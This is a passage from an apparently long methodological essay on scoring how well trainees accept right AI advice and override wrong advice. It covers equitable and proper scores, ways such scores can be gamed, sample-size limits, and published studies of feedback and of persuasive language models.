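In 1992, Gandin and Murphy turned the lesson into a formal requirement, which they called equitability. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) lists its two conditions. First, everyone who answers at random, or gives the same answer every time, must have the same expected score. Second, the score must be a weighted sum of the four counts in a table like Finley's, with weights that depend only on how often the event occurs. Only Peirce's score, or a rescaled version of it, meets both conditions.

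Hogan and colleagues think the second condition can be dropped but defend the first, because without it a score will sometimes rank a guesser above someone with skill. Final accuracy almost does this in the worked example. If E had accepted one more piece of wrong advice, E would have finished at 79%, below A's 80%.

They also found that several measures considered equitable are equitable only when there are many cases. The "equitable threat score", for example, gives guessers an expected score above zero, which falls below 0.01 only after about 30 forecasts. The usual correction for d′ has a similar fault, since it gave A a d′ of 0.25 for copying. The table instead uses the proportional correction, which gives both A and B exactly zero.

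| Score | A | B | C | D | E | Improves with discrimination? | Same mark for A, B and C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 80% | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | yes | no |
| RAIR | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | for right advice only | no |
| RSR | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 | for wrong advice only | no |
| Mean of RAIR and RSR | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.71 | yes | yes |
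| Youden's J | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.42 | yes | yes |
| d′ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.47 | 1.25 | yes | yes |
| Reliance loss (lower is better) | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.90 | no | no |
| Discrimination loss (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.30 | 0.10 | yes | no |
| Skill score of stated probabilities | −0.55 | −1.83 | −0.09 | 0.29 | – | yes, if calibrated | no |

In the last row, A states 100% in every disagreement, B states 0% and C states 50%. D's figure comes from her four ratings, and E gave no ratings. The best constant report, 65%, has a skill score of exactly 0.

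Three of the nine rows pass both tests. Two of those are the same score on different scales, because J is twice the mean of RAIR and RSR, minus one. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some researchers add up correct reliance on the AI and correct reliance on oneself. This works if they add the two rates, but not if they add the numbers of cases, because that gives accuracy within disagreement again.

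Jolliffe explains in *Playing the score*, a talk to forecasters, that people can raise their accuracy by changing some of their answers at random if more than half of their "yes" answers, or more than half of their "no" answers, are wrong. Finley would have been more accurate if he had dropped all 100 of his warnings, because 72 were wrong. Half of E's overrides were wrong, which is exactly the limit, so E ties with A on accuracy.

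Published studies mostly report scores that blanket trust or distrust can beat. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 report RAIR and 9 report RSR, so at least one reports RAIR without RSR. Eight report the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which people changed to the AI's answer. A gets a perfect score on both RAIR and the switch fraction. This does less harm in an experiment, where participants usually don't know how they are scored, than it would in a course where they do.

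A and B get a J of zero every time, but C's zero is only what a guesser can expect on average. Over 34 disagreements, luck would typically move a guesser's J by about 0.18 in either direction. If the pass mark were a J of 0.2, a trainee who couldn't tell good advice from bad would do better to guess than to copy the AI, because guessing would give them roughly one chance in eight of passing. In an exercise with only seven disagreements, with the AI right in five of them, the chance would be one in three.

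### Honest probabilities cannot have equal marks

The skill score in the last row could not have passed the second test, because a strictly proper rule can't give every constant report the same expected score. Suppose a trainee knows only that the AI is right in 65% of disagreements. The rule must give her a better expected score for always reporting 65% than for always reporting 100% or 0%. Otherwise she would have no reason to report honestly.

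Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove this for any score that averages a separate mark for each case. They suspect that it is also true of skill scores, whose denominators depend on all the cases at once, but they don't prove it. (Resolution gives every constant report zero, but it isn't proper.)

Jolliffe and Stephenson put honesty first when forced to choose. They suggest counting a forecaster as skilled only if she beats the best score possible without skill. In the worked example, that is a Brier score of 0.228, which comes from always saying 65%. This seems a good rule for a course because neither blanket trust nor blanket distrust can earn a pass, even though they get different marks.

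What honesty means is less clear when the trainee can only accept or override. *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) examines how equitability, propriety and consistency relate to hedging. According to Hogan and colleagues' summary, Jolliffe argues that a forecaster's real belief is nearly always a probability, so a flat "yes" or "no" differs from that belief and is in that sense hedged. A trainee who thinks the advice is 70% likely to be right cannot express that by accepting it.

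Consistency is a weaker requirement. The instructor gives trainees a rule for turning a probability into a decision, such as "accept if the advice is more likely right than wrong". A score is consistent with that rule if following the rule produces the best expected score. Wilson and Ebert, in a guide to checking weather forecasts, write that the best threshold for saying "yes" depends on the score used. An instructor who teaches one threshold but grades with a score that favours another penalises trainees for doing what they were taught.

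### The cost ratio hidden in J

J has this problem. In the 34 disagreements, J is the number of pieces of right advice accepted divided by 22, minus the number of pieces of wrong advice accepted divided by 12. Suppose a trainee faces one more decision and believes the advice has a chance p of being right. Overriding adds nothing to J, while accepting changes it, on average, by

- p/22 − (1 − p)/12

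This is positive only when 12p > 22(1 − p), or p > 22/34 (about 65%), which is the base rate among disagreements. The threshold for accuracy is 50%, because accuracy counts both errors equally.

At 60%, the two scores reward opposite decisions. In ten such disagreements, a trainee who accepted all the advice could expect six correct decisions, against four if she overrode it. But accepting it would lower her J by 0.06 (6/22 − 4/12 = −0.06).

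The reason becomes visible when J is written as a cost:

- 22 × (1 − J) = right advice overridden + (22/12) × wrong advice accepted

For D, both sides equal 9.5. So ranking trainees on J is the same as ranking them on accuracy within disagreement, with each acceptance of wrong advice counted 22/12 (about 1.8) times as much as an override of right advice. This is the cost-weighted score from the discussion of final accuracy, with k set by the mix of cases rather than by how much worse a wrong road is than a delay.

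The hidden ratio can be extreme. With the 95%-accurate assistant, the advice was right in 27 disagreements and wrong in 2, so the ratio was 13.5 and the threshold 93%. A trainee who was 90% sure the advice was right would have to override it to avoid lowering her J, and she would be wrong nine times out of ten. If the opposing force changed its habits so that the assistant was right in 12 disagreements and the trainee in 22, the threshold would drop to 35%, and she could raise her J by accepting advice that was probably wrong.

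By the same arithmetic, one missed tornado counts as much as 54 false alarms. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, notes that when events are this rare, the score depends almost entirely on how many of them the forecaster caught. That weighting may be about right for tornadoes, but the mix of cases in a staff exercise would match the consequences of the errors only by coincidence.

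No other weighting of the two errors avoids this, because blanket trust and blanket distrust cost the same only when k is 22/12. An instructor therefore can't both choose her own cost ratio and give the two blanket policies equal marks. If the costs are known, reflecting them should probably take priority over equal marks. Trainees' decisions can then also be scored against the best unskilled score, by subtracting the trainee's cost from that of the blanket policy with the lower cost.

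| Trainee | Saving over the cheaper blanket policy, k = 1 | Saving, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A (accepts everything) | 0 | −26 |
| B (accepts nothing) | −10 | 0 |
| C (accepts half, at random) | −5 | −13 |
| D (accepts often, with judgement) | 5 | 6 |
| E (accepts seldom, with judgement) | 0 | 7 |

Neither A nor B can score above zero, whatever the costs. E scores zero at k = 1, tying with A again, because this score measures results and not discrimination alone.

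J remains a good choice when nobody can say how bad each kind of error is. Its threshold does no harm in the worked example, where the visible cue puts the chance that the advice is right at 95% or 21%, so thresholds of 50% and 65% lead to the same decisions. The decisions would differ only for advice whose chance of being right falls between the two thresholds. Hogan and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of bias next to any measure of skill, because once the base rate is known, it still takes two numbers to describe a table of four counts. For a trainee, the measure of bias would be the share of advice accepted, which shows whether a low J comes from poor judgement or from a different threshold.

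### A score that forecasters did exploit

Capable people will submit a nearly constant answer if the score rewards it, as happened in a 2008 American Meteorological Society competition to classify radar observations as frozen precipitation, liquid precipitation or none. The organisers meant to use the multi-category version of Peirce's score, but the web page they cited contained a misprint. Its formula divided by a quantity based on how often entrants forecast each category instead of how often each category occurred.

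*Probabilistic Hedging of a Skill Score* describes how Gordon, Kilminster and Ziegler exploited the wrong denominator. That denominator shrinks almost to zero when nearly all the forecasts are the same, so a tiny amount of skill produces a huge score. Their program had estimated honest probabilities for all 363 observations, but their official entry called 362 of them "frozen" and one "none", a forecast the program was 98% sure of.

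This entry scored 0.730 under the misprinted formula, while Gordon and colleagues' two more useful sets of answers scored 0.334 and 0.303. Under the correct formula, the entry scored 0.007. Gordon and colleagues admit that it was worthless as a classification and say they chose it because it had a good chance of winning. The organisers discovered the misprint only after the team queried its result. The same formula had also decided the previous year's competition. An instructor could have caught the error in minutes by running a few constant and nearly constant sets of answers through the formula before announcing it.

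### Deliberately wrong first answers

J gives no credit for always accepting or always overriding AI advice, but a trainee can still game it through the first answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which uses RAIR and RSR in an experiment, restricts both scores to cases where the first answer differs from the AI's advice, as Schemmer and colleagues do. The same restriction applies to J and d′, and none of these scores penalises a wrong first answer.

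Suppose a trainee recognises 20 easy cases that she and the assistant would both get right. She deliberately enters the wrong route first, then switches when the assistant names the right one. Each case counts as right advice accepted. If the assistant unexpectedly got one wrong, she would lose nothing, because her first answer and the advice would both be wrong, and RSR leaves such cases out. Her only risk is that a case is harder than she thinks.

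| Trainee | First answers correct | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, honest | 70% | 70% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B, 20 false first answers | 50% | 70% | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| E, honest | 70% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| E, 20 false first answers | 50% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

B still ignores all the advice and makes the same final decisions, but now has a higher J than E earned honestly. E overtakes D, and E's d′ also rises, from 1.25 to about 1.90.

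This is an inference from the formulas, and researchers don't appear to have reported anyone doing it. Most participants in reliance studies have had little reason to, but a trainee who knows that J counts toward a grade would have a reason.

Marking the first answer too can discourage this cheating, but only if that mark carries enough weight. If the grade were a plain average of first-answer accuracy and J, B would get 0.35 by being honest and 0.49 by cheating. B's first false answer lowers first-answer accuracy by one point and raises J by more than four, so the first answer would need over four times J's weight to remove the temptation. Testing trainees unaided on similar cases is probably simpler, with questions for anyone whose first answers are much worse in the exercise, as B's would be at 50% instead of 70%.

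Another remedy is to use J only for feedback and grade on a score that doesn't involve first answers, such as final accuracy minus the assistant's accuracy. Trainees can't change this score by giving false first answers. It gives 5 points to D, 0 to A and E, and less than zero to B and C, which matches the savings at k = 1.

Numerical estimates have the same weakness. Suppose a trainee privately counts 50 vehicles, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. If she had written 20 as her first estimate, the same final answer would have given a weight of 0.88, and if she had written 100, it would have given 1.13. A first figure far from what she believes, in either direction, brings the weight close to 1, so she doesn't need to guess whether the AI's estimate will be above or below her own. A trainee who wanted to seem open to advice could do this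 without changing any of her final estimates. This too is a calculation, not an observation of what trainees do.

Marking the first answer works well here. In his talk, Jolliffe gives squared error as an example of a score consistent with the instruction to forecast the mean. If the instructor marks the first and final estimates separately by squared error and leaves the weight of advice out of the grade, a trainee does best by giving her real expectation both times.

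### Ranking the class

Ranking trainees against each other can give them a reason to misstate their confidence, even under a strictly proper scoring rule. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. These forecasters typically do best by exaggerating their probabilities toward 0% or 100%. This makes well-calibrated people look overconfident, so an instructor might give a trainee remedial lessons for a fault that the ranking produced.

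Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example that is easy to adapt to trainees judging AI advice. One trainee thinks the advice is 80% likely to be right and expects her only rival to say 90%. If she says 80%, she beats him only when the advice is wrong, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95%, she beats him whenever it is right, which she thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.02 but makes her four times as likely to come first.

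Ranking can distort forecasts in practice. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, held on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. He was a skilled statistician with time to spare, so his case does not show how many trainees would do the same. Danz and colleagues found that people shaded their reports toward 50% when each was paid individually. It is unclear whether that tendency or the pressure from ranking would be stronger in a ranked class.

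The simplest remedy is to mark every trainee against a fixed standard and not publish a ranking. If there has to be a single winner, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no method of choosing one without an element of chance can always make honesty the one best choice. Their alternative builds on *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, in which Kilgour and Gerchak pay each forecaster according to her own score minus the average score of the others. Witkowski and colleagues turn that difference into a chance of winning a lottery. With two trainees and a score of 1 minus the squared error, the chance is

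- (1 + own score − rival's score) / 2

The trainee who believes the probability is 80% would expect a 50.5% chance of winning if she said 80%, and 49.4% if she said 95%. Honesty is again the better strategy, but only slightly, and the better forecaster wins only slightly more often than the worse one. If each case has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries, the best forecaster becomes more likely to win as the number of cases grows. Honesty remains the best strategy only if trainees can learn nothing about the other cases from the outcome of one, which may not be true of cases built around the same opposing force. A lottery might be acceptable for awarding a prize at the end of a course, but few trainees would accept one as the basis for a grade.

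## Using the scores in a training course

D kept 9 of 12 right answers against wrong advice, which gives an RSR of 0.75, but 12 decisions can't fix the figure closely. The standard error measures how far a rate from a limited number of cases typically falls from the rate the trainee would show over very many:

- Standard error = √[rate × (1 − rate) / number of cases]

The standard error of D's RSR is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 12), or 0.125. A rough 95% range extends two standard errors either way, so D's real rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to nearly 1. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take 75 AI-wrong disagreements. The example has 12 in every 100 cases, so D would have to work through 625 cases, which would take more than 100 hours at ten minutes each.

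J is even less certain, because it combines two uncertain rates. D's J of 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.15. D's J is 0.15 higher than E's, but the standard error of that difference is 0.20, so the example doesn't establish that D is the better judge of advice. If their rates stayed the same, each trainee would need about 700 cases for the difference to reach two standard errors.

The 95%-accurate assistant gives only 2 AI-wrong disagreements in 100 cases, so collecting the 75 needed to measure RSR would take 3,750 cases. For the experienced officer, RAIR is harder to measure than RSR. She had only 6 AI-right disagreements in 100 cases, so measuring her RAIR of about 0.82 with the same standard error would take 1,000 cases.

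### Getting by with fewer cases

Researchers mostly avoid the problem by studying groups. Bo and colleagues calculated that about 200 answers in each condition would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 in their ratio of acceptance rates, and they got them from 100 people answering two questions each. Instructors can also pool trainees' decisions to evaluate their teaching. Twenty trainees with 12 AI-wrong disagreements each provide 240 decisions, which would put the standard error of the class's RSR near 0.03 but would not make any one trainee's grade more certain.

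To score an individual, an instructor can pool results from several sessions. Six exercises of 100 cases would give D 72 AI-wrong disagreements, nearly the required 75. But pooling assumes that D's skill stays constant, while the course is meant to improve it. If D improves, the pooled score will understate D's current skill.

Another option is a hierarchical estimate, like the one Peters and Scharlau used, which moves each trainee's raw score toward the class average. Suppose the class averages an RSR of 0.70, and trainees' real rates typically differ from that by 0.10. Then

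- Estimate = 0.70 + w × (raw score − 0.70)
- w = 0.10² / (0.10² + squared standard error)

With 12 cases and a rate of 0.70, the squared standard error is 0.0175 and w is 0.36, so E's raw score of 0.92 becomes 0.78. With 75 cases, w would be 0.78 and the same raw score would become 0.87. The method keeps a lucky run from counting too much, but it is awkward for grading because a trainee's mark depends on her classmates' scores. It can also hide an extreme habit, since trainee A kept none of the 12 right answers and would still get 0.45.

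Showing more wrong advice reduces the number of cases needed the most. If the assistant is wrong in half of the cases instead of a fifth, and the trainee is still right in 60% of the cases where it is wrong, 250 cases are enough to provide the 75 AI-wrong disagreements. For the 95%-accurate assistant, raising the share of wrong advice to half would reduce the number from 3,750 to 375. The precision of J improves less, because the extra AI-wrong cases replace AI-right ones. In a 100-case exercise split evenly, the standard error of D's J falls only from 0.15 to 0.13.

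RAIR, RSR and J need no adjustment after an evenly split exercise, because each rate covers only one kind of advice. Final accuracy has to be reweighted to match how often the AI is right and wrong in normal use. D would be right in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 45% of those where it is wrong, so D's raw accuracy in the exercise would be 70%. Reweighting gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%, which is D's original score. The same correction raises A's accuracy from 50% back to 80%.

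Reweighting assumes that trainees treat each piece of advice as they would in normal use, but they may not if they notice that the assistant has become worse. The instructor should also draw the extra errors at random from mistakes the assistant has made, because errors picked for being instructive may be easier to spot.

### Tutorials and feedback

There is little evidence on whether teaching improves these scores. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tried to correct people's overestimation of their own ability. They gave 249 people recruited online two batches of six logic questions, each question with four possible answers. Participants answered each question, saw advice, and answered again. The advice was right on four of the six questions in each batch. Between the batches, participants answered four more questions. Half of them did these as a tutorial, in which anyone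 whose final answer was wrong saw the right one, with reasons for it and against their own choice.

After each batch, participants guessed how many questions they had got right. The tutorial group included 87 people who had guessed wrongly after the first batch, and their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their reliance changed in opposite directions:

| Tutorial participants | RAIR before | RAIR after | RSR before | RSR after |
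|---|---|---|---|---|
| had overestimated their score (50 people) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| had underestimated their score (37 people) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Both rates rose among the overestimators, who seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to accept advice. Their gains did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance, but the underestimators' losses did. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that the tutorial may have given the underestimators an illusion of superiority over the AI.

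Luck could explain much of both changes. People who overestimated their score had mostly done badly in the first batch, partly through bad luck, and those who underestimated it had mostly done well, partly through good luck. Luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so the first group would tend to improve and the second to decline even without a tutorial. Accuracy did rise from 46% to 51% among the overestimators and fall from 73% to 55% among the underestimators. Comparing everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids this problem, and that comparison found no significant effect on any measure. Each batch also contained only two pieces of wrong advice, so a participant's RSR depended on two decisions at most.

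Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested simpler feedback in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. They had 80 students sort products into faulty and intact by the length of bars on a screen, with an aid advising on each product. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students (a d′ of 2.6) and 70% of the time for the rest (a d′ of 1.05). Everyone practised with feedback. Then, over 200 products, half of each group continued to see "you were right" or "you were wrong" after every decision.

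| | d′ of the aid alone | d′ with the aid, no feedback | d′ with the aid and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| better aid | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| worse aid | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

Without an aid, the students had a d′ of 1.79. As in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, this d′ measures how well they did the task itself, not how well they told right advice from wrong. Feedback made students follow both aids more closely. The simplest explanation is that it raised their acceptance tendency, which helped when the aid was better than they were. The result doesn't show that they learned which advice to doubt. Their trust ratings didn't change, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

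If the worse aid's errors were independent of the students' own, Wiczorek and Meyer go too far in thinking the students should have ignored it. Someone who ideally weighed the aid's advice against their own judgment could then have reached a d′ of up to 2.1, above the unaided 1.79. The students reached only 1.6 with the aid, so they probably used the advice poorly, and telling them whether they were right did not fix this.

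### Letting trainees see the aid fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) studied what happens when trainees experience a diagnostic aid's failures instead of only hearing about them. They analysed data from 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail, but only about half saw it fail in training, where it missed two out of ten faults.

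In the test that followed, the aid missed a fault for the first time after nine correct alarms. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. At the second miss, the rates were nearly equal, at 22% and 18%, so the first group seem to have learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

The students did not apply this lesson to the aid's diagnoses. When it gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of them carried out the wrong repair, split about equally between the two groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse pattern. Trainees who experienced false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. A staff course would therefore have to include each type of error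 that officers need to catch. Practice with wrong routes may do little to help an officer notice that the assistant has left out a threat.

Neither result establishes better discrimination. Each student saw only one false diagnosis, which is too few for an RSR, and Bahner and colleagues don't report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. They did measure checking, as the share of the relevant readings that a student looked at before ordering a repair. Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of those readings on earlier faults, while those who missed it had checked 49%. Checking is useful to record in a course because every case provides data on it, including those where the aid is right. But checking isn't sufficient, since one in five of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at everything needed to disprove it.

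The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic about automation bias, the tendency to follow a faulty aid or to miss what it misses. It concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent this bias in novices or experts. The false diagnosis fits that conclusion, but the missed alarms suggest that training can at least reduce one kind of error for a while in a small group of students.

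### Results with language models

Unlike the aids in those experiments, a language model can argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether feedback protects people from a persuasive model. In their first experiment, 123 students answered two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told which answer to defend. Depending on the student, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each of these conversations.

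In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. It changed the minds of 95% of those who had only seen it be right, 80% of those who had seen a mixed record and 61% of those who had only seen it be wrong. So feedback did affect acceptance. Across the four experiments, people with feedback followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which means people had not noticed the difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also gave its participants no feedback and found no sign of learning overall.

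The fifth conversation also tests discrimination directly, because every case was a disagreement and the model was right in about half. Students accepted its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference well within chance. They had learned how much to trust the model overall, but they couldn't tell a sound argument from a false one. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident of their own answer, which is a reason to teach trainees the subject before teaching them when to rely on AI advice.

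Knowing which assistant to trust is still a useful skill, but it can be mistaken for skill at judging individual claims. Suppose an exercise mixes advice from an assistant that is always right with advice from one that is always wrong, under different names. Trainees who accepted 67% of the first assistant's advice and 21% of the second's would have a J of 0.46, even if they had looked only at the names and judged none of the claims. An exercise meant to test how well trainees judge claims should use one assistant throughout.

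The next table gives comparable figures for three studies of language models and other recent AI advice. The last column is the first percentage minus the second.

| Study and condition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, fifth conversation | 76% | 82% | −6 |
| Bo and colleagues, plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Same questions, with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
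| Same questions, uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Same questions, argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, one display | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Same task, a richer display | 77% | 65% | 13 |

The richer display raised acceptance of right and wrong advice by about nine points each and did not change discrimination. These rates cover all cases, not only disagreements. The disclaimer is the one clear improvement in the table, but the evidence for it is weak. Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons of their ratio across two tasks, so one result at p = 0.04 could well be luck. They also doubt that a fixed warning would keep working, because people learn to ignore warnings they see all the time.

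*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from having the AI ask users questions. People became more likely to follow right suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones, so their discrimination improved. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference. Showing past performance probably led them to rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong.

### Raising the stakes

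None of the training experiments above varied the incentives. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju paid everyone for correct answers, and Wiczorek and Meyer gave everyone lottery tickets for points. Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing the effort of checking against what a correct answer is worth to them. For example, people are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss than about the mood of a tweet. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when the reward for checking is higher.

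Over-reliance could still fall because people accept less advice overall, both correct and incorrect. Instructors could easily test this by making a random half of the cases count double and telling trainees which ones. If higher stakes improve judgement, J should be higher in those cases. If they only make trainees more wary of the advice, RSR will rise and RAIR will fall.

### Military practice

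In their 1998 work on training trust in military decision aids, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman argued that users need to learn when an aid's conclusions deserve trust, rather than hold a single attitude toward the aid. In the worked example, that would mean teaching trainees to look for the recent sighting.

No armed force appears to have published a score for how well its staff accept right AI advice and override wrong advice, or official guidance that sets a pass mark, so a staff college would have to set its own standard. It could give the same cases to experienced officers first and compare trainees' scores with theirs. Both groups would need to use the same assistant, because the scores change with the assistant's errors.

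### What to tell the trainee

A single number suits a pass mark or a comparison between classes, but two counts give a trainee more to act on. E accepted 11 of 22 pieces of right advice and 1 of 12 pieces of wrong advice. These counts show that E is too cautious, which a J of 0.42 does not. They also show how few cases the assessment is based on.

Going through the cases can show what E was too cautious about. Of the 22 disagreements in which the assistant was right, 19 had the favourable cue. E overrode the assistant in 11 of the 22, so at least 8 of those overrides went against a favourable cue. Similarly, at least two of the three pieces of wrong advice that D accepted lacked the cue. An instructor who groups the cases by cue can tell E to accept advice more often when the assistant cites a recent sighting, and D to be more careful when it doesn't.

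Reviewing cases takes the most time, but trainees who never see the answers may leave an exercise most confident in their wrong decisions. On the law school questions, Bo and colleagues' participants gained more confidence after wrong reliance decisions than after right ones.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how a course might combine immediate and summary feedback. Before working with the AI, participants stated the probability that each of 100 cells was of a certain type. They saw feedback after every cell and, after each set of 50, their chance of winning a bonus. For reliance, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests three separate kinds of feedback: on the true answer, on the AI's accuracy, and on both the AI's advice and the person's own first answer. The third kind fits the sequential protocol best, because it shows trainees how often each source was right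 when the two disagreed. Experiments that compare one number, two numbers and case review in a reliance course seem to be lacking, so the choice between them depends more on reasoning than on evidence.

### Advice without a single right answer

All these scores require an answer key, and much of what a staff would ask a language model to produce has none. A draft plan can't be right or wrong as a whole, but an instructor can break it into claims that can be, such as that the bridge can carry a tank or that the reserve can reach the crossing within four hours. *Is That Clear?* used a related method, in which each participant received one response that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke a single one. The responses were still free-form text, but the researchers knew where the errors were.

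Suppose a plan contains 20 checkable claims, 4 of them false, and the trainee marks the ones she disputes. If she disputes 3 of the false claims and 2 of the true ones, she has accepted 14 of the 16 true claims and 1 of the 4 false ones, so her J is 14/16 − 1/4, or about 0.63. She gave no answers before seeing the plan, so the score also reflects what she already knew, as on any concurrent record. The instructor could ask her about each claim beforehand, but the questions would show her where to look, and noticing a doubtful claim is part of the skill.

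Breaking up plans also gives the instructor more decisions to score per hour, but judgements within a plan are correlated, because a trainee who misreads the map will misjudge several claims. If the correlation is 0.2, ten claims in one plan carry about as much information as 3.6 separate cases. The claims also differ in importance, so the instructor may want to give a claim about the bridge more weight than the spelling of a village's name.

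Some of the content is hard to mark as true or false. An instructor can turn an omission into a claim, such as "the plan allows time to refuel", but can't mark "the enemy commander will probably be cautious" without deciding what the enemy commander is like. The scenario's writers can decide that for an exercise, but nobody can for a real operation. A plan may also be bad even if all its claims are true, so an experienced officer has to judge the plan as a whole.
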